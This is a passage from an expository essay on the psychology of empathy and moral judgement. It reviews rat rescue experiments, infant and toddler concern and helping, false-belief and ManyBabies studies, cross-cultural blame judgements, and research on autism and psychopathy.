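- **A soaked rat.** *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a 2021 review mainly about rescue in ants, describes an apparatus with a pool in one chamber. A rat on dry ground could pull a chain that let a soaked rat out of the water into a third chamber, where the two couldn't meet. Rats still pulled it. This is good evidence that they don't need the prospect of company.
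- **An empty tube.** The same review reports that rats that had freed their cagemates went on opening the tube just as often and as quickly when it was empty. Here the action had apparently become a habit, or rewarding in itself.
- **Rats already trained to open the door.** Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, first taught rats to open the door and measured how quickly they did so when nobody was inside. The rats opened it more often and faster for a cagemate. So habit isn't the whole explanation, but a rat that wants company would do the same.

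Some researchers also question whether the trapped rat is distressed at all. In *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024) found that hamsters left alone with an open tube tended to stay near it or in it. In another experiment, hamsters kept going back into the tube after being locked in it for 15 minutes at a time. If being trapped isn't unpleasant, the free animal has no distress to share or relieve. But the findings may not apply to rats, and an animal may like an open tube but dislike being locked in one. The soaked rat is a better test on this point because it seems much less likely to want to stay where it is.

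### What the free rat feels

In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) tested whether feeling plays a part in helping. They gave free rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. The treated rats were less likely to free a trapped cagemate, but they still opened a tube to get chocolate, so they were not simply too drowsy to work the door. This suggests that a free rat helps partly because the situation upsets it.

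The rats lost interest in helping once the drug had calmed them. This result fits the view that they only wanted relief, but it also fits Monsó's account, in which a rat's concern for its cagemate consists in being distressed about it, so a drug that removes the distress also removes the concern. The study therefore makes it less likely that the rats helped without feeling anything, but it doesn't show whether they wanted relief or were concerned for their cagemates.

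A newer drug experiment is harder to interpret. *The entactogen MDMA (3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine, "Ecstasy") disrupts helping behaviour* (2026) tested 67 pairs of rats with the pool method, giving each helper a different soaked partner every day so that acquaintance could not motivate it. MDMA disrupted helping. If rats help for company, the opposite result might be expected, since people take the drug partly because it makes them feel sociable. But MDMA changes a rat's mood, attention and movement all at once, so it could have disrupted helping for many reasons.

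Rats are also more likely to free a trapped rat if they know its strain. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal et al., 2014) reported that 33 of 47 rats learned to free a rat of a familiar strain, but only 5 of 24 learned to free one of an unfamiliar strain. The trapped rats' alarm calls did not differ between the two conditions. If rats opened the tube just to stop an unpleasant noise, they should have freed strangers as often. So the bad-music account needs an addition, perhaps that rats catch distress more readily from familiar strains. The result resembles Batson's finding that women did more for a worker who resembled them, and it doesn't show that the rats felt concern, just as Batson's finding doesn't show that the women took the worker's perspective.

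The closest animal counterpart to Batson's easy escape came in 2019, when Joana Carvalheiro and her colleagues added a dark compartment to the arena. Rats dislike bright, open spaces, so the free rat now had somewhere pleasant to go. All but one of these rats still learned to free their cagemates, but they took longer than rats that couldn't get away. The delay suggests that some of them were partly motivated by relief, or just that the dark was attractive. If they only wanted to avoid an unpleasant scene, it is hard to explain why they came back and opened the door. They could still have wanted company. An experiment that combined the dark compartment with the separate chamber for the rescued rat would test both explanations at once.

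None of the rat experiments can show whether rats read minds. Povinelli and Vonk's logical problem applies to them all, since a rat that only reads behaviour could respond to the smells, sounds and movements of a trapped or soaked rat. The experiments are more useful for Monsó's question, because they can give evidence of an emotion and an urge to help. She doesn't require an animal to help every time leaving would be easier, since other motives can stop it from helping. A rat that stayed in the dark compartment could still have been upset about its cagemate and felt some urge to go to it.

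## What young children understand when they comfort and help

Babies, like rats, can't tell researchers what they think another person feels. But babies grow into children who can, and researchers can watch how they treat other people as they develop. Nobody thinks newborns mindread, so if children show concern before they can attribute any mental state, concern doesn't depend on mindreading. If they show it only once they can attribute distress, the timing at least fits Nichols's view.

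### From contagious crying to comforting

Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, as Simner reported in 1971. Martin Hoffman, whose remark about getting rid of one's own distress gave Nichols a target, also produced the best-known account of what happens next. He held that children's empathy changes as their idea of other people develops, roughly in this order:

1. For most of the first year, another's crying sets off a *global* distress, and the baby has no clear idea of who is upset.
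2. Around her first birthday, she begins to see that someone else is hurt, but she deals with it as if it had happened to her. She watches a friend fall and cry, then buries her head in her own mother's lap.
3. During the second year, she tries to comfort the other child, but with whatever would comfort her.
4. From the age of two or three, she understands that others have feelings and needs of their own, and her help suits them better.
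5. Late in childhood, she can feel for people because of their *circumstances*, such as poverty or a long illness, even if they seem cheerful at the moment.

Feeling for someone because of their circumstances comes last in Hoffman's order and takes the most understanding. Sober and Wilson thought it took very little, but Hoffman was thinking of lasting conditions such as poverty. A toddler who knows nothing about poverty may still understand that a broken toy is bad for its owner.

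Hoffman describes a 13-month-old who looked distressed when an adult looked sad, and then offered the adult a beloved doll. Hoffman thought such gifts show that children this age still confuse other people's inner states with their own. Nichols argues the opposite, because a child who had mistaken the adult's sadness for her own would have kept the doll. Toddlers also offer things that comfort, rather than trying one odd action after another as people do with an unfamiliar stereo. Nichols concludes that the child attributes distress to the adult and uses her own experience to decide what might relieve it.

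A young child who brings a doll to someone in distress knows who needs it. It is less clear that she attributes a feeling to that person, since she may have learned that her own crying stops when a doll arrives and applied this to others. That explanation works better for a cry than for a sad face, because she hears her own crying but seldom sees her own face. However, she could also have learned how to respond to a sad face by watching a parent comfort a sibling.

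Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and her colleagues measured how common such responses are. In a study they published in 1992, they trained mothers to record how their one-year-olds responded to other people's distress, and also to act out distress themselves. Nichols reports how often the children responded with concern:

| Age | Real distress | Acted distress |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 months | 9% | 8% |
| 18–20 months | 10% | 23% |
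| 23–25 months | 25% | 27% |

Even at age two, children showed no concern on about three occasions out of four. Concern and comforting were only weakly related at 18–20 months but clearly related by 23–25 months. Some of the younger children may have been concerned without knowing what to do, and some may have patted someone or fetched something without much feeling.

### Concern before the first birthday

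Nichols argues, against Sober and Wilson, that sympathy may depend on mindreading, since children show it only after their first birthday.

One of Nichols's own sources casts doubt on his timetable. Radke-Yarrow, Zahn-Waxler and Chapman (1983) found that infants of 10–12 months did not yet comfort others. Over the next six to eight months, the infants' general agitation faded and they began to approach people in distress. But in the passage Nichols quotes, Radke-Yarrow and her colleagues also write that concerned attention *remained* prominent over this period, which implies that it was there at the start.

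Later researchers looked for concern in younger infants. Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler (2011) followed 37 infants from 8 to 16 months of age. The infants saw their mothers pretend to hurt themselves and watched a video of a crying baby. At 8 and 10 months, they already showed moderate concern in their faces, voices and gestures, and seemed to explore what was wrong, for instance by looking back and forth between the mother's face and the place she had hurt. They rarely tried to help before their first birthday but did so much more often in their second year. Few became very upset themselves, contrary to what Hoffman's stage of global distress would suggest. Davidov and colleagues (2021) reported signs of concern in three-month-olds.

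If these reports are right, sympathy begins before the first birthday. Nichols could reply that mindreading does too. One study he cites as evidence of rudimentary mindreading, by Amanda Woodward (1998), found that infants well under a year old notice which object a person is reaching for. But that study is about goals. To defend the claim that attribution comes first, he would need evidence that infants of a few months attribute *distress*.

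The infant studies weaken the argument that sympathy, because it arrives later in development, must depend on mindreading, but they don't establish the opposite view. A three-month-old can't fetch a cup or leave the room, so researchers can't give her the choice Batson gave his participants. Observers have to judge concern from a furrowed brow or a soft sound, and an infant who has caught some of her mother's distress and is curious about it might look much the same.

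### Helping with a task and helping with a feeling

Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2006) tested whether 24 children aged 18 months would help an adult who was having trouble. In one task, he accidentally dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and tried but failed to reach it. In another, he carried a pile of magazines to a cabinet and bumped into its closed doors. In control versions, he didn't need help. For example, he threw the peg down on purpose. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, and they helped more when the adult needed it than in the control versions. They seem to have responded to what he was trying to do, since the peg was on the floor in both versions of the peg task.

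The adult had a problem but was not in distress. Roessler and Perner report that Svetlova and her colleagues asked in 2010 whether young toddlers who help are concerned for the other person at all. Children may return a peg simply because they enjoy joining in with adults, want approval or find the activity fun.

Svetlova's group compared children of 18 and 30 months. An adult needed an object either to complete a task or to feel better, as when she was cold and the child had a blanket nearby. She made her need clearer step by step until the child helped. The 18-month-olds helped readily with tasks but needed much more prompting when the adult's need was emotional. The 30-month-olds did better. Children of both ages found it hardest to give up something of their own.

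Seeing that someone is cold and that a blanket would help is harder than seeing what a hand is reaching for, so the younger children may have cared but not known what to do. Roessler and Perner take the later arrival of emotional helping to show that children's relationships with others become richer, not that indifferent children start to care.

In *A construct divided* (2014), Kristen Dunfield argues that helping, sharing and comforting require a child to understand different things about others, and that they develop along different paths. If so, a toddler who understands goals well enough to return a peg may still attribute goals, feelings, both or neither to someone she comforts.

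### A victim who shows no distress

In all the studies of comforting described so far, someone cries, groans or looks sad. Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) removed these signs. Children of 18 and 25 months watched one adult take or destroy another's belongings, for instance by tearing up a picture the victim had drawn. The victim watched with a neutral face and said nothing. In a comparison condition, the first adult did something similar but harmless, such as tearing a blank sheet of paper instead of the picture. Children looked at the victim with more concern when she had lost something. They were also more likely to help her later, and those who had shown more concern tended to help more.

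This is difficult to explain if concern begins only when a child detects signs of distress. The victim didn't cry or look sad, so the children had no distress to catch or copy. Paper was torn in the comparison condition too, so the difference must have come from something about what had happened to the victim rather than from the tearing itself.

A child who only reads behaviour might still respond this way. She has seen children cry when someone takes their things, so she could expect the woman to cry. But she would have to predict distress behaviour from the situation, which takes more than catching an emotion from a face. The result therefore suggests that Monsó's account describes only part of toddlers' concern. It doesn't refute her, because she says only that empathy with visible distress is *sufficient* for a moral motive.

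Nichols's concern mechanism also requires the thought that someone is in distress, so on his account the toddlers must have attributed distress to a woman who showed none. Vaish and her colleagues favour a similar explanation and call the response "affective perspective taking", meaning the child works out how the victim feels from what has happened to her. Sober and Wilson could offer a simpler explanation, that the children were sorry about the picture for her sake. The experiment doesn't decide between these explanations, because a child who thinks "she must be sad" and one who thinks "that's bad for her" would both look concerned.

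### When children understand beliefs

The view that concern requires perspective taking depends on how early children can understand other minds. Evidence from standard false-belief tests, like the one with the hidden chocolate, is fairly consistent. Some researchers had reported success at the age of three, or found changes to the task that improved children's answers, so *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 178 studies. It still found a strong trend with age, from mostly wrong answers in younger children to mostly right ones in older preschoolers. Making the task easier improved the answers but didn't remove the trend.

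These tests require children to follow a story and answer a question. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon used a test without words. Infants of 15 months watched a woman put a toy in one of two boxes, and the toy then moved to the other box. When the woman hadn't seen it move, infants looked longer if she reached for the toy's real location than if she reached for where she had left it, as though this surprised them. In Southgate, Senju and Csibra's *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds* (2007), an eye-tracker recorded where 25-month-olds looked before an actor moved. They looked towards where a person with a false belief would search. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) reviewed evidence that infants reason about goals, knowledge, ignorance and false beliefs.

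If infants can do all this, the toddlers who comfort friends may be capable of much more perspective taking than Nichols supposed. But when Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) tried to build on the looking-time findings, they could not reproduce them. Their 18-month-olds seemed to have no clear expectation about what someone with a false belief would do. Powell and colleagues suggested that children of this age may keep track of whether a person knows something, but not of what the person mistakenly believes. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds several non-verbal tests, and could not replicate earlier results on either the anticipatory-looking test or a test in which the child communicated with an adult.

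Some failed replications involved adults, who understand false beliefs. So a failed replication may mean that the test is poor rather than that the people taking it lack the ability.

### The ManyBabies 2 experiment

ManyBabies is a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together. Its second project began by testing whether toddlers distinguish a character who knows where something is from one who doesn't, a simpler question than whether they understand false beliefs. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* reported results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The full manuscript, led by Tobias Schuwerk and Dora Kampis, appears in Zimmer's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*.

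Participants watched a cartoon bear chase a mouse. The mouse ran into a forked tunnel with two exits, came out of one and hid in the box beside it. The bear followed through the tunnel and found the mouse. In the test, which followed four such trials, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear saw where the mouse ended up. In the ignorance condition, the bear saw the mouse enter the tunnel, then left and came back only after the mouse had settled in the second box. In both conditions, the bear then entered the tunnel, and the picture froze for four seconds while the researchers recorded which exit participants watched.

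Someone who takes account of what the bear has seen should look more at the mouse's exit when the bear knows where the mouse is than when it doesn't. Adults did, by about 20 percentage points of their looking time. Toddlers looked at that exit more when the bear *didn't* know, by about 10 points, though their first looks gave no clear evidence of a difference.

The toddlers' looking showed that they expected the bear to go where the mouse was, both in the practice trials and in the knowledge condition. But they didn't take account of the bear's ignorance in the way the researchers had predicted. This may have been because they weren't checking what the bear could see. In a further analysis, adults looked back and forth between the two animals more often while the mouse was changing boxes if the bear was there to watch, but toddlers showed no reliable difference.

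Zimmer and her co-authors warned in advance against reading too much into such a result. They had designed the scenes to match a later test of false beliefs, and a simpler chase might reveal an ability this one missed. Toddlers may also have got bored, since they anticipated the bear's exit less and less over the practice trials, while adults improved. In another study in the thesis, 27-month-olds distinguished "know" from "think" and preferred the speaker who claimed to know, which is some evidence that children near the top of the age range understand something about knowledge.

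The results weaken the case for basing the perspective-taking view of concern on infants' understanding of beliefs. Children of 18 to 27 months comfort people, but it is uncertain whether they take account of what others know. Nichols's view is less affected because it requires only the attribution of distress, which none of these experiments tested. Children may well attribute distress before they understand beliefs. Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, describes a gradual progression from understanding basic desires to understanding false beliefs.

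### A minimal theory of mind

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill (2009) suggested that people have two ways of keeping track of others' beliefs. One is flexible, demanding and slow to develop. The other is quick and limited, and infants might have it. In a later paper, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) described a *minimal theory of mind* that could do the quick system's work without any concept of belief. It has four main elements:

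- A person's *field* is, roughly, the set of objects that are near enough, and not hidden, for the person to notice.
- A person *encounters* an object when it is in their field.
- A person *registers* an object at a place if they encountered it there and haven't since encountered it elsewhere.
- A person looking for an object will act as if it were where they register it.

The puppet that hides its chocolate and leaves has encountered the chocolate only in the first hiding place, so it still registers the chocolate there and will look there. An infant who reasons like this makes the right prediction without thinking about what the puppet believes.

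The theory also predicts that a minimal mindreader can't anticipate mistakes about identity, because registering relates a person to an object and a place but leaves out how the person thinks of the object. Suppose Lois sees Clark Kent walk into an office and doesn't know that he is Superman. If she needs Superman, she won't look in the office. A minimal mindreader would expect her to, because there is only one man and she registers him there. Infants who could correctly predict such mistakes would have to be using something richer. Zimmer's co-authors mention some findings that young children do understand how the same thing can appear differently to different people, though these findings conflict with much of the other evidence.

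Minimal theory of mind would explain why infants might pass some non-verbal tests years before they can answer questions about beliefs, but it doesn't explain the ManyBabies 2 result. The bear in the ignorance condition never registered the mouse in either box, so an infant who keeps track of registrations should have treated that bear differently from a bear that saw the mouse hide. Povinelli and Vonk could also object that an infant might do just as well by remembering which objects had been in front of whom. Whether tracking registrations counts as mindreading depends on whether a state that has some of the functions of belief must be mental.

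In *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs*, Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer (2022) take another middle position, proposing that children first understand beliefs practically, by responding to a misinformed person they are dealing with, and only later theoretically. For example, a toddler might lead her father away from the wrong cupboard before she could predict where a stranger on a screen would look. On this view, it matters less if toddlers do badly with a cartoon bear. But tests based on interaction should then be more reliable, and the one Doerrenberg and colleagues tried did not replicate either.

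Both proposals deal with beliefs, and neither explains why a child would care that someone is upset. An infant could keep perfect track of where people last saw their toys without caring whether anyone got their toys back.

### Do infants prefer those who help?

Researchers have also studied what infants think of helpers. In a well-known experiment that Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published in 2007, infants watched a wooden shape with eyes struggle to climb a hill. One character pushed it up, and another pushed it down. When the experimenters offered the infants the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Many people took this as evidence that some moral evaluation begins in the first year.

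The fourth ManyBabies project repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reported that 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, of whom 567 were included in the analysis. About 49% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. In a comparison condition, characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, and about 56% of infants chose the one that pushed it up, which was also not reliably different from chance. The researchers concluded that the preference in this hill experiment is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later or doesn't exist.

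The result affects claims about infants' moral judgement more than claims about their concern. Choosing between two characters is a way of evaluating them, and a baby could feel sorry for the climber without thinking badly of the character that pushed it down. Even if infants had preferred helpers, that would not have shown that they would help anyone themselves.

Toddlers may judge helpers by their intentions, even when a false belief makes the help fail. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, showed toddlers a character that wanted a toy and two others that each opened a box. When the two had seen the toys change places, toddlers preferred the one that opened the box with the wanted toy. When they hadn't, toddlers preferred the one that opened the box where the toy used to be, which meant to help but was misinformed. If the finding holds up, these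 toddlers could connect what someone believes with whether they mean well, which would be sophisticated mindreading. But the finding needs to be replicated, because it combines two abilities, tracking false beliefs and preferring helpers, that have been hard to find in young children in larger studies and replications.

### What a correlation can show

Psychologists have also asked whether children who are better at mindreading, or "theory of mind", are kinder. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12. The correlation between theory of mind and prosocial behaviour (helping, sharing, comforting and other behaviour that benefits others) was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Differences in theory of mind therefore account for less than 4% of the variation in prosocial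 behaviour.

The studies provide little evidence about toddlers, even though comforting first becomes common at that age. *Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood* points out that only seven of the 76 studies included children under three, and none of those seven used a standardised test of theory of mind.

A later meta-analysis, *Theory of mind, empathy, and prosocial behavior in children and adolescent* (Qiu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), combined 24 studies of 16,265 people aged 2 to 19 and found a similar correlation between theory of mind and prosocial behaviour, 0.24. For children of six and under, it was again 0.19. The correlation was 0.28 when participants rated their own behaviour and 0.12 when their parents did, but overall the way researchers measured behaviour made no statistically significant difference. In a separate analysis of 29 studies, empathy was more closely related to prosocial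 behaviour, with a correlation of 0.36.

The correlation Qiu and colleagues report can't show that theory of mind is a "necessary cognitive basis" of prosocial behaviour, as they claim. It can show that children with a better theory of mind tend to behave more prosocially, but not that children without one can't. Children who understand others better may help more because they notice more needs and know what to do about them. Children who often help may also learn more about other people by doing so. Either would produce a correlation even if children could care about others without any theory of mind.

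A small correlation also doesn't show that theory of mind is unnecessary. Everyone needs lungs to run, but differences between healthy runners' lungs might do little to predict who wins a race. If concern requires the ability to attribute distress, and every child in these studies has that ability, something else must explain why some are kinder than others. In some groups, more advanced mindreading may even go with less helping. In *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, a stranger asked young people to do an extra task that they were free to refuse. Children with better theory of mind were more likely to help, but adolescents with better theory of mind were less likely to.

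To test whether concern requires an ability, researchers need to look for children who lack that ability and see whether any of them show concern. Twelve-month-old Sarah and 15-month-old Michael are good candidates for children who don't understand false beliefs, unless the disputed infant studies are right. A single child who clearly lacked that understanding and clearly comforted a friend for the friend's sake would be stronger evidence than any correlation. Nobody yet has a test that would identify a child who cannot attribute distress, because a one-year-old who thinks that her friend is sad and one who responds only to the tears may both fetch the cup.

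## What judging blame requires, and the evidence from autism and psychopathy

Suppose a cyclist hit the woman on the pavement and hurt her ankle, either because his brakes failed or because he aimed at her. A witness might see the same collision either way, and the woman needs the same help, but most people would blame the cyclist far more if he had aimed at her. Judging him requires considering what he intended, which someone comforting her can ignore, so blaming seems to depend more on mindreading than comforting does.

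Psychologists study how people judge blame by using pairs of stories. *Mind attribution is for morality* (Young and Waytz, 2013) describes a pair in which Grace makes coffee for a co-worker while they tour a chemical factory. In the first story, she adds powder from a container labelled "toxic", believing it is poison, but it is sugar and the co-worker is fine. In the second, the label reads "sugar" and Grace believes it, but the powder is poison and the co-worker dies. Almost everyone judges the failed poisoning worse than the fatal accident.

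Grace's movements are the same in both stories, but a behaviour reader could still tell them apart by the labels on the containers. It might learn that people scold those who take powder from containers marked "toxic" and excuse those who take it from containers marked "sugar". This is Povinelli and Vonk's logical problem applied to blame. But the rule fails if Grace can't read, or if she saw someone swap the containers, and each new case would need a further rule. An observer who asks what Grace believed can use the same method for all of them. This doesn't prove that judging blame requires mindreading, but it is hard to see how a creature without mindreading could judge unfamiliar cases well.

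People also take account of mental states that make no difference to what happens. In another experiment Young and Waytz describe, hijackers order Bill to shoot Frank, who has been having an affair with Bill's wife, and threaten to kill both men and the other passengers if he refuses. Participants held Bill more responsible if he wanted Frank dead than if he had forgiven Frank and was horrified at having to shoot him, though he shot Frank in both versions.

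### How children come to excuse accidents

Piaget told children about two boys. John opens a door, not knowing that a tray of fifteen cups is behind it, and breaks them all. Henry breaks one cup while trying to take some jam without permission. Younger children often said John was naughtier because he had broken more cups, while older children tended to choose Henry. Piaget took this to show that children judge first by outcomes and later by intentions.

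His stories were demanding because a child had to compare two boys who differed in both their intentions and the damage they caused. Simpler methods show that children pay some attention to intentions much earlier. *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* reports that in puppet-show experiments, three- and four-year-olds' judgements about niceness and punishment followed what the puppets meant to do. Their answers about which puppet they liked followed the puppets' intentions less consistently.

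Children find it harder to excuse someone whose mistake comes from a false belief. In *The Accidental Transgressor* (2011), Killen, Mulvey and colleagues tested 162 children aged about three and a half, five and a half and seven and a half. In their story, a boy helping to tidy up throws away a bag, not knowing that it contains a classmate's cupcake. Children who failed the false-belief task were more likely to think the boy meant harm and should get into trouble. Children did not commonly credit him with good intentions until they were seven or eight.

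Children need more than an understanding of false beliefs to excuse an accident. Young and Waytz point out that many five-year-olds pass the standard false-belief test but still judge a person who mistakes poison for sugar as harshly as a deliberate poisoner. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) asked whether children shift from judging outcomes to judging intentions because their moral concepts change, or only because they get better at mindreading and at controlling their first reactions. They found that children between four and eight began to use intentions to decide who was naughty before they used them to decide who deserved punishment, and concluded that moral concepts do change. Adults show a trace of the same pattern, since outcomes affect their judgements about punishment more than their judgements about whether an act was permissible.

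### Beliefs in the brain

The right temporo-parietal junction, a brain region above and behind the right ear, responds when people think about others' beliefs. *Innocent intentions* (Young and Saxe, 2009) found that adults in whom this region responded more strongly during moral judgement were more forgiving of accidents. This was a correlation, but in a later experiment Young and her colleagues briefly disrupted the region with magnetic stimulation. Participants then relied less on beliefs and more on outcomes, judging failed attempts to harm more leniently. This is better evidence that thinking about beliefs contributes to blame, although the region also helps people shift their attention, and the stimulation may have disrupted that too.

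Patients with damage to a different region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, judged attempted harm *more* permissible than accidental harm. Young and Waytz suggest that these patients understand that Grace meant to kill but don't have the usual emotional response to her intention. If so, ordinary blame depends on emotion as well as mindreading, much as Nichols thinks helping does.

### Where intentions count for less

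Most of this research comes from large industrial societies. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, questioned 322 people in Los Angeles, a Ukrainian village and eight small-scale societies, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania and Himba herders in Namibia. Participants heard stories about someone who struck another person, poisoned a village well, stole a bag or ate a forbidden food. The versions differed in whether the person acted deliberately or by accident, or in whether they had a motive for the act or a reason not to do it.

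Across the ten societies taken together, the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale were about five times higher when there was intent or motive. The effect was much greater for theft (twenty times) than for the food taboo (one and a half times). Among the societies, it was largest in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village, and there was no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. Even for the poisoned well, intentions made little or no difference in some places.

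Barrett and colleagues conclude that people everywhere take some account of reasons for acting, but not always in the same way. Every society they studied excused hitting someone in self-defence or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. These excuses are weak evidence of mindreading, since a behaviour reader could notice who struck first or that a house was burning. Yasawans surely can read minds, but their customs discourage speculation about other people's reasons in some contexts, so they may be able to work out someone's intentions but give them little weight.

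Research in Madagascar supports this explanation. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe even when the couple don't know they are related, and that the whole community must repair the damage. Yet Malagasy people understand the difference between deliberate and unwitting incest. Astuti and Bloch think people are considering both who is to blame and what would become of society if such things happened. In the United States, too, Young and Saxe (2011) found that innocent intentions excused harm more than they excused incest or eating something taboo.

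People can condemn an act, or demand that someone make up for it, without asking what anyone intended. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others* points out that people everywhere judge by observable actions and outcomes in some contexts. A Los Angeles driver can get a speeding fine even if she didn't know how fast she was going. A creature that judged only in this way would have something like a code of penalties, but it would treat a cyclist who hit someone because his brakes failed the same as one who did it on purpose.

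### Blair's violence inhibition mechanism

The psychologist James Blair argued in the 1990s that a basic kind of moral judgement needs no mindreading. His claim concerns a distinction that the psychologist Elliot Turiel and others had studied in children, between *moral* rules, such as not hitting a classmate, and *conventional* rules, such as not chewing gum in class. Nichols reports that children treat moral violations as more serious and explain why they are wrong by pointing to harm or unfairness. They also say that chewing gum is fine at a school with no rule against it, but that hitting people is wrong even without a rule.

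Smetana and Braeges (1990) found parts of this distinction in children under three. It also appears where people take authority very seriously. In a 1986 study of Amish teenagers, all said that working on Sunday would not be wrong if God had made no rule about it, but over 80% said that hitting would still be wrong.

Blair's explanation begins with the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's suggestion that a dog stops attacking when its opponent shows signs of submission. Blair proposed that humans have a similar *violence inhibition mechanism*:

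1. Another's distress, or something a person has come to associate with distress, activates the mechanism.
2. The person finds this activation unpleasant.
3. The person therefore judges the events that activate it to be bad.

On this account, a child regards hitting differently from chewing gum because hitting makes people cry. She needn't think about what they feel.

Blair supported this with studies of two groups. Autistic children generally do badly on false-belief tests, but they responded physiologically to pictures of distressed faces much as other children did. They also judged conventional rules easier to change than moral ones, and their answers were unrelated to how they did on false-belief tests. Offenders with psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves callousness, shallow emotions and a lack of remorse, showed little physiological response to others' distress. Unlike other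 prisoners, they did not significantly distinguish moral from conventional violations, and they seldom mentioned the victim's welfare when explaining what was wrong.

If Blair is right, Higgins's distress at Jane's crying might be the beginning of moral judgement as well as of concern.

### Nichols's reply to Blair

Nichols objects that Blair underestimates autistic children. They can often tell what another person sees, and they understand that people are happy when they get what they want and sad when they don't. They can probably attribute distress too. So their success at distinguishing moral from conventional rules doesn't show that children can do so without mindreading. This seems right, and it means the autism evidence fits Nichols's view as well as Blair's.

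Nichols also argues that distress and wrongdoing are too different for distress to explain our judgements of wrongdoing. Injured earthquake victims, a man who trips over a rock and a recording of simulated sobs may all upset us, but we don't think that anyone has done wrong. The obvious way to exclude these cases is to ask whether someone is really suffering and whether another person caused it on purpose. Blair can't exclude them this way, because both questions are about mental states.

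This is a serious objection to Blair's account of moral judgement as a whole, but a weaker one to his account of the task. The violations in the task are simple acts such as hitting and pulling hair, and a child could learn that these are associated with crying, and that chewing gum isn't, without considering anyone's intentions. But success at the task would then show little about her ability to judge blame, since she never has to distinguish an accident from an attack.

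Biologists have also rejected Lorenz's explanation of how the mechanism evolved. He thought animals stopped attacking rivals that submitted because this benefited their species, but natural selection rarely favours a trait for that reason. Submission signals may instead help animals settle their rank. This is more of a problem for Blair's account of evolution than for his claim about people, who might find others' distress unpleasant for some other reason.

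Nichols proposes that moral judgement depends on attributing distress, a body of information about which harms are wrong, and the concern mechanism. The information is needed because even preschoolers know that causing distress is sometimes acceptable, as when a dentist does it. People with psychopathy know that hitting hurts, but Nichols tentatively suggests that if their concern mechanism is defective, they may not see the hurt as an especially important reason not to hit.

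Both accounts also leave out wrongs without a victim. In a study by Haidt and colleagues, poorer participants judged disgusting acts, such as eating one's dead dog, much as they judged moral violations, but richer participants didn't. Levy (2013) adds in *Psychopaths and blame* that the supposed marks of moral rules don't always occur together. Pinching someone harms them but is less serious than blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour, and a boxer can give others permission to punch him. The task therefore tests how people think about some harms and can't serve as a general test of moral understanding.

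### What psychopathic offenders know

Blair's offenders tended to say that *every* violation would be wrong, even if someone in authority had permitted it. This mistake was surprising, because if they thought that all rules were merely conventional, they should have said that hitting is fine when an authority allows it. Blair suggested that the prisoners wanted to seem reformed in the hope of early release.

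Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, designed a test in which nobody could gain by condemning everything. They gave 109 offenders a list of violations and told them that half would be wrong even if no rule prohibited them. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the violations, although IQ and some psychopathic traits did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that people with psychopathy can't know what is morally wrong.

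Levy answers that Aharoni and colleagues asked offenders what ordinary people would think, whereas Blair had asked for their own judgements. An anthropologist can report which acts a community condemns without condemning them herself. The instructions also helped offenders by telling them how many violations belonged in each group. The emotional traits of psychopathy *did* predict worse performance, as we would expect if a lack of feeling for victims makes the task harder.

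Other research supports Levy's distinction between knowing a standard and holding it. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment in which some online participants said whether they found actions in moral dilemmas acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ in both their own standards and what they think society's are. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathic traits made people more tolerant of frightening others but had little effect on their judgements about physical harm. These participants came from the community, however, and their traits may be much milder than those of Blair's prisoners.

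The accident stories give the clearest sign of mindreading without the usual feeling. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that offenders with psychopathy judged accidental harm more leniently than other people do. They gave full weight to the person's innocent intention, presumably because the harm to the victim did not upset them. Most people excuse Grace less readily because they are also reacting to a death. In this one respect, people with psychopathy follow more closely than others the principle that intentions matter more than outcomes.

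### A double dissociation?

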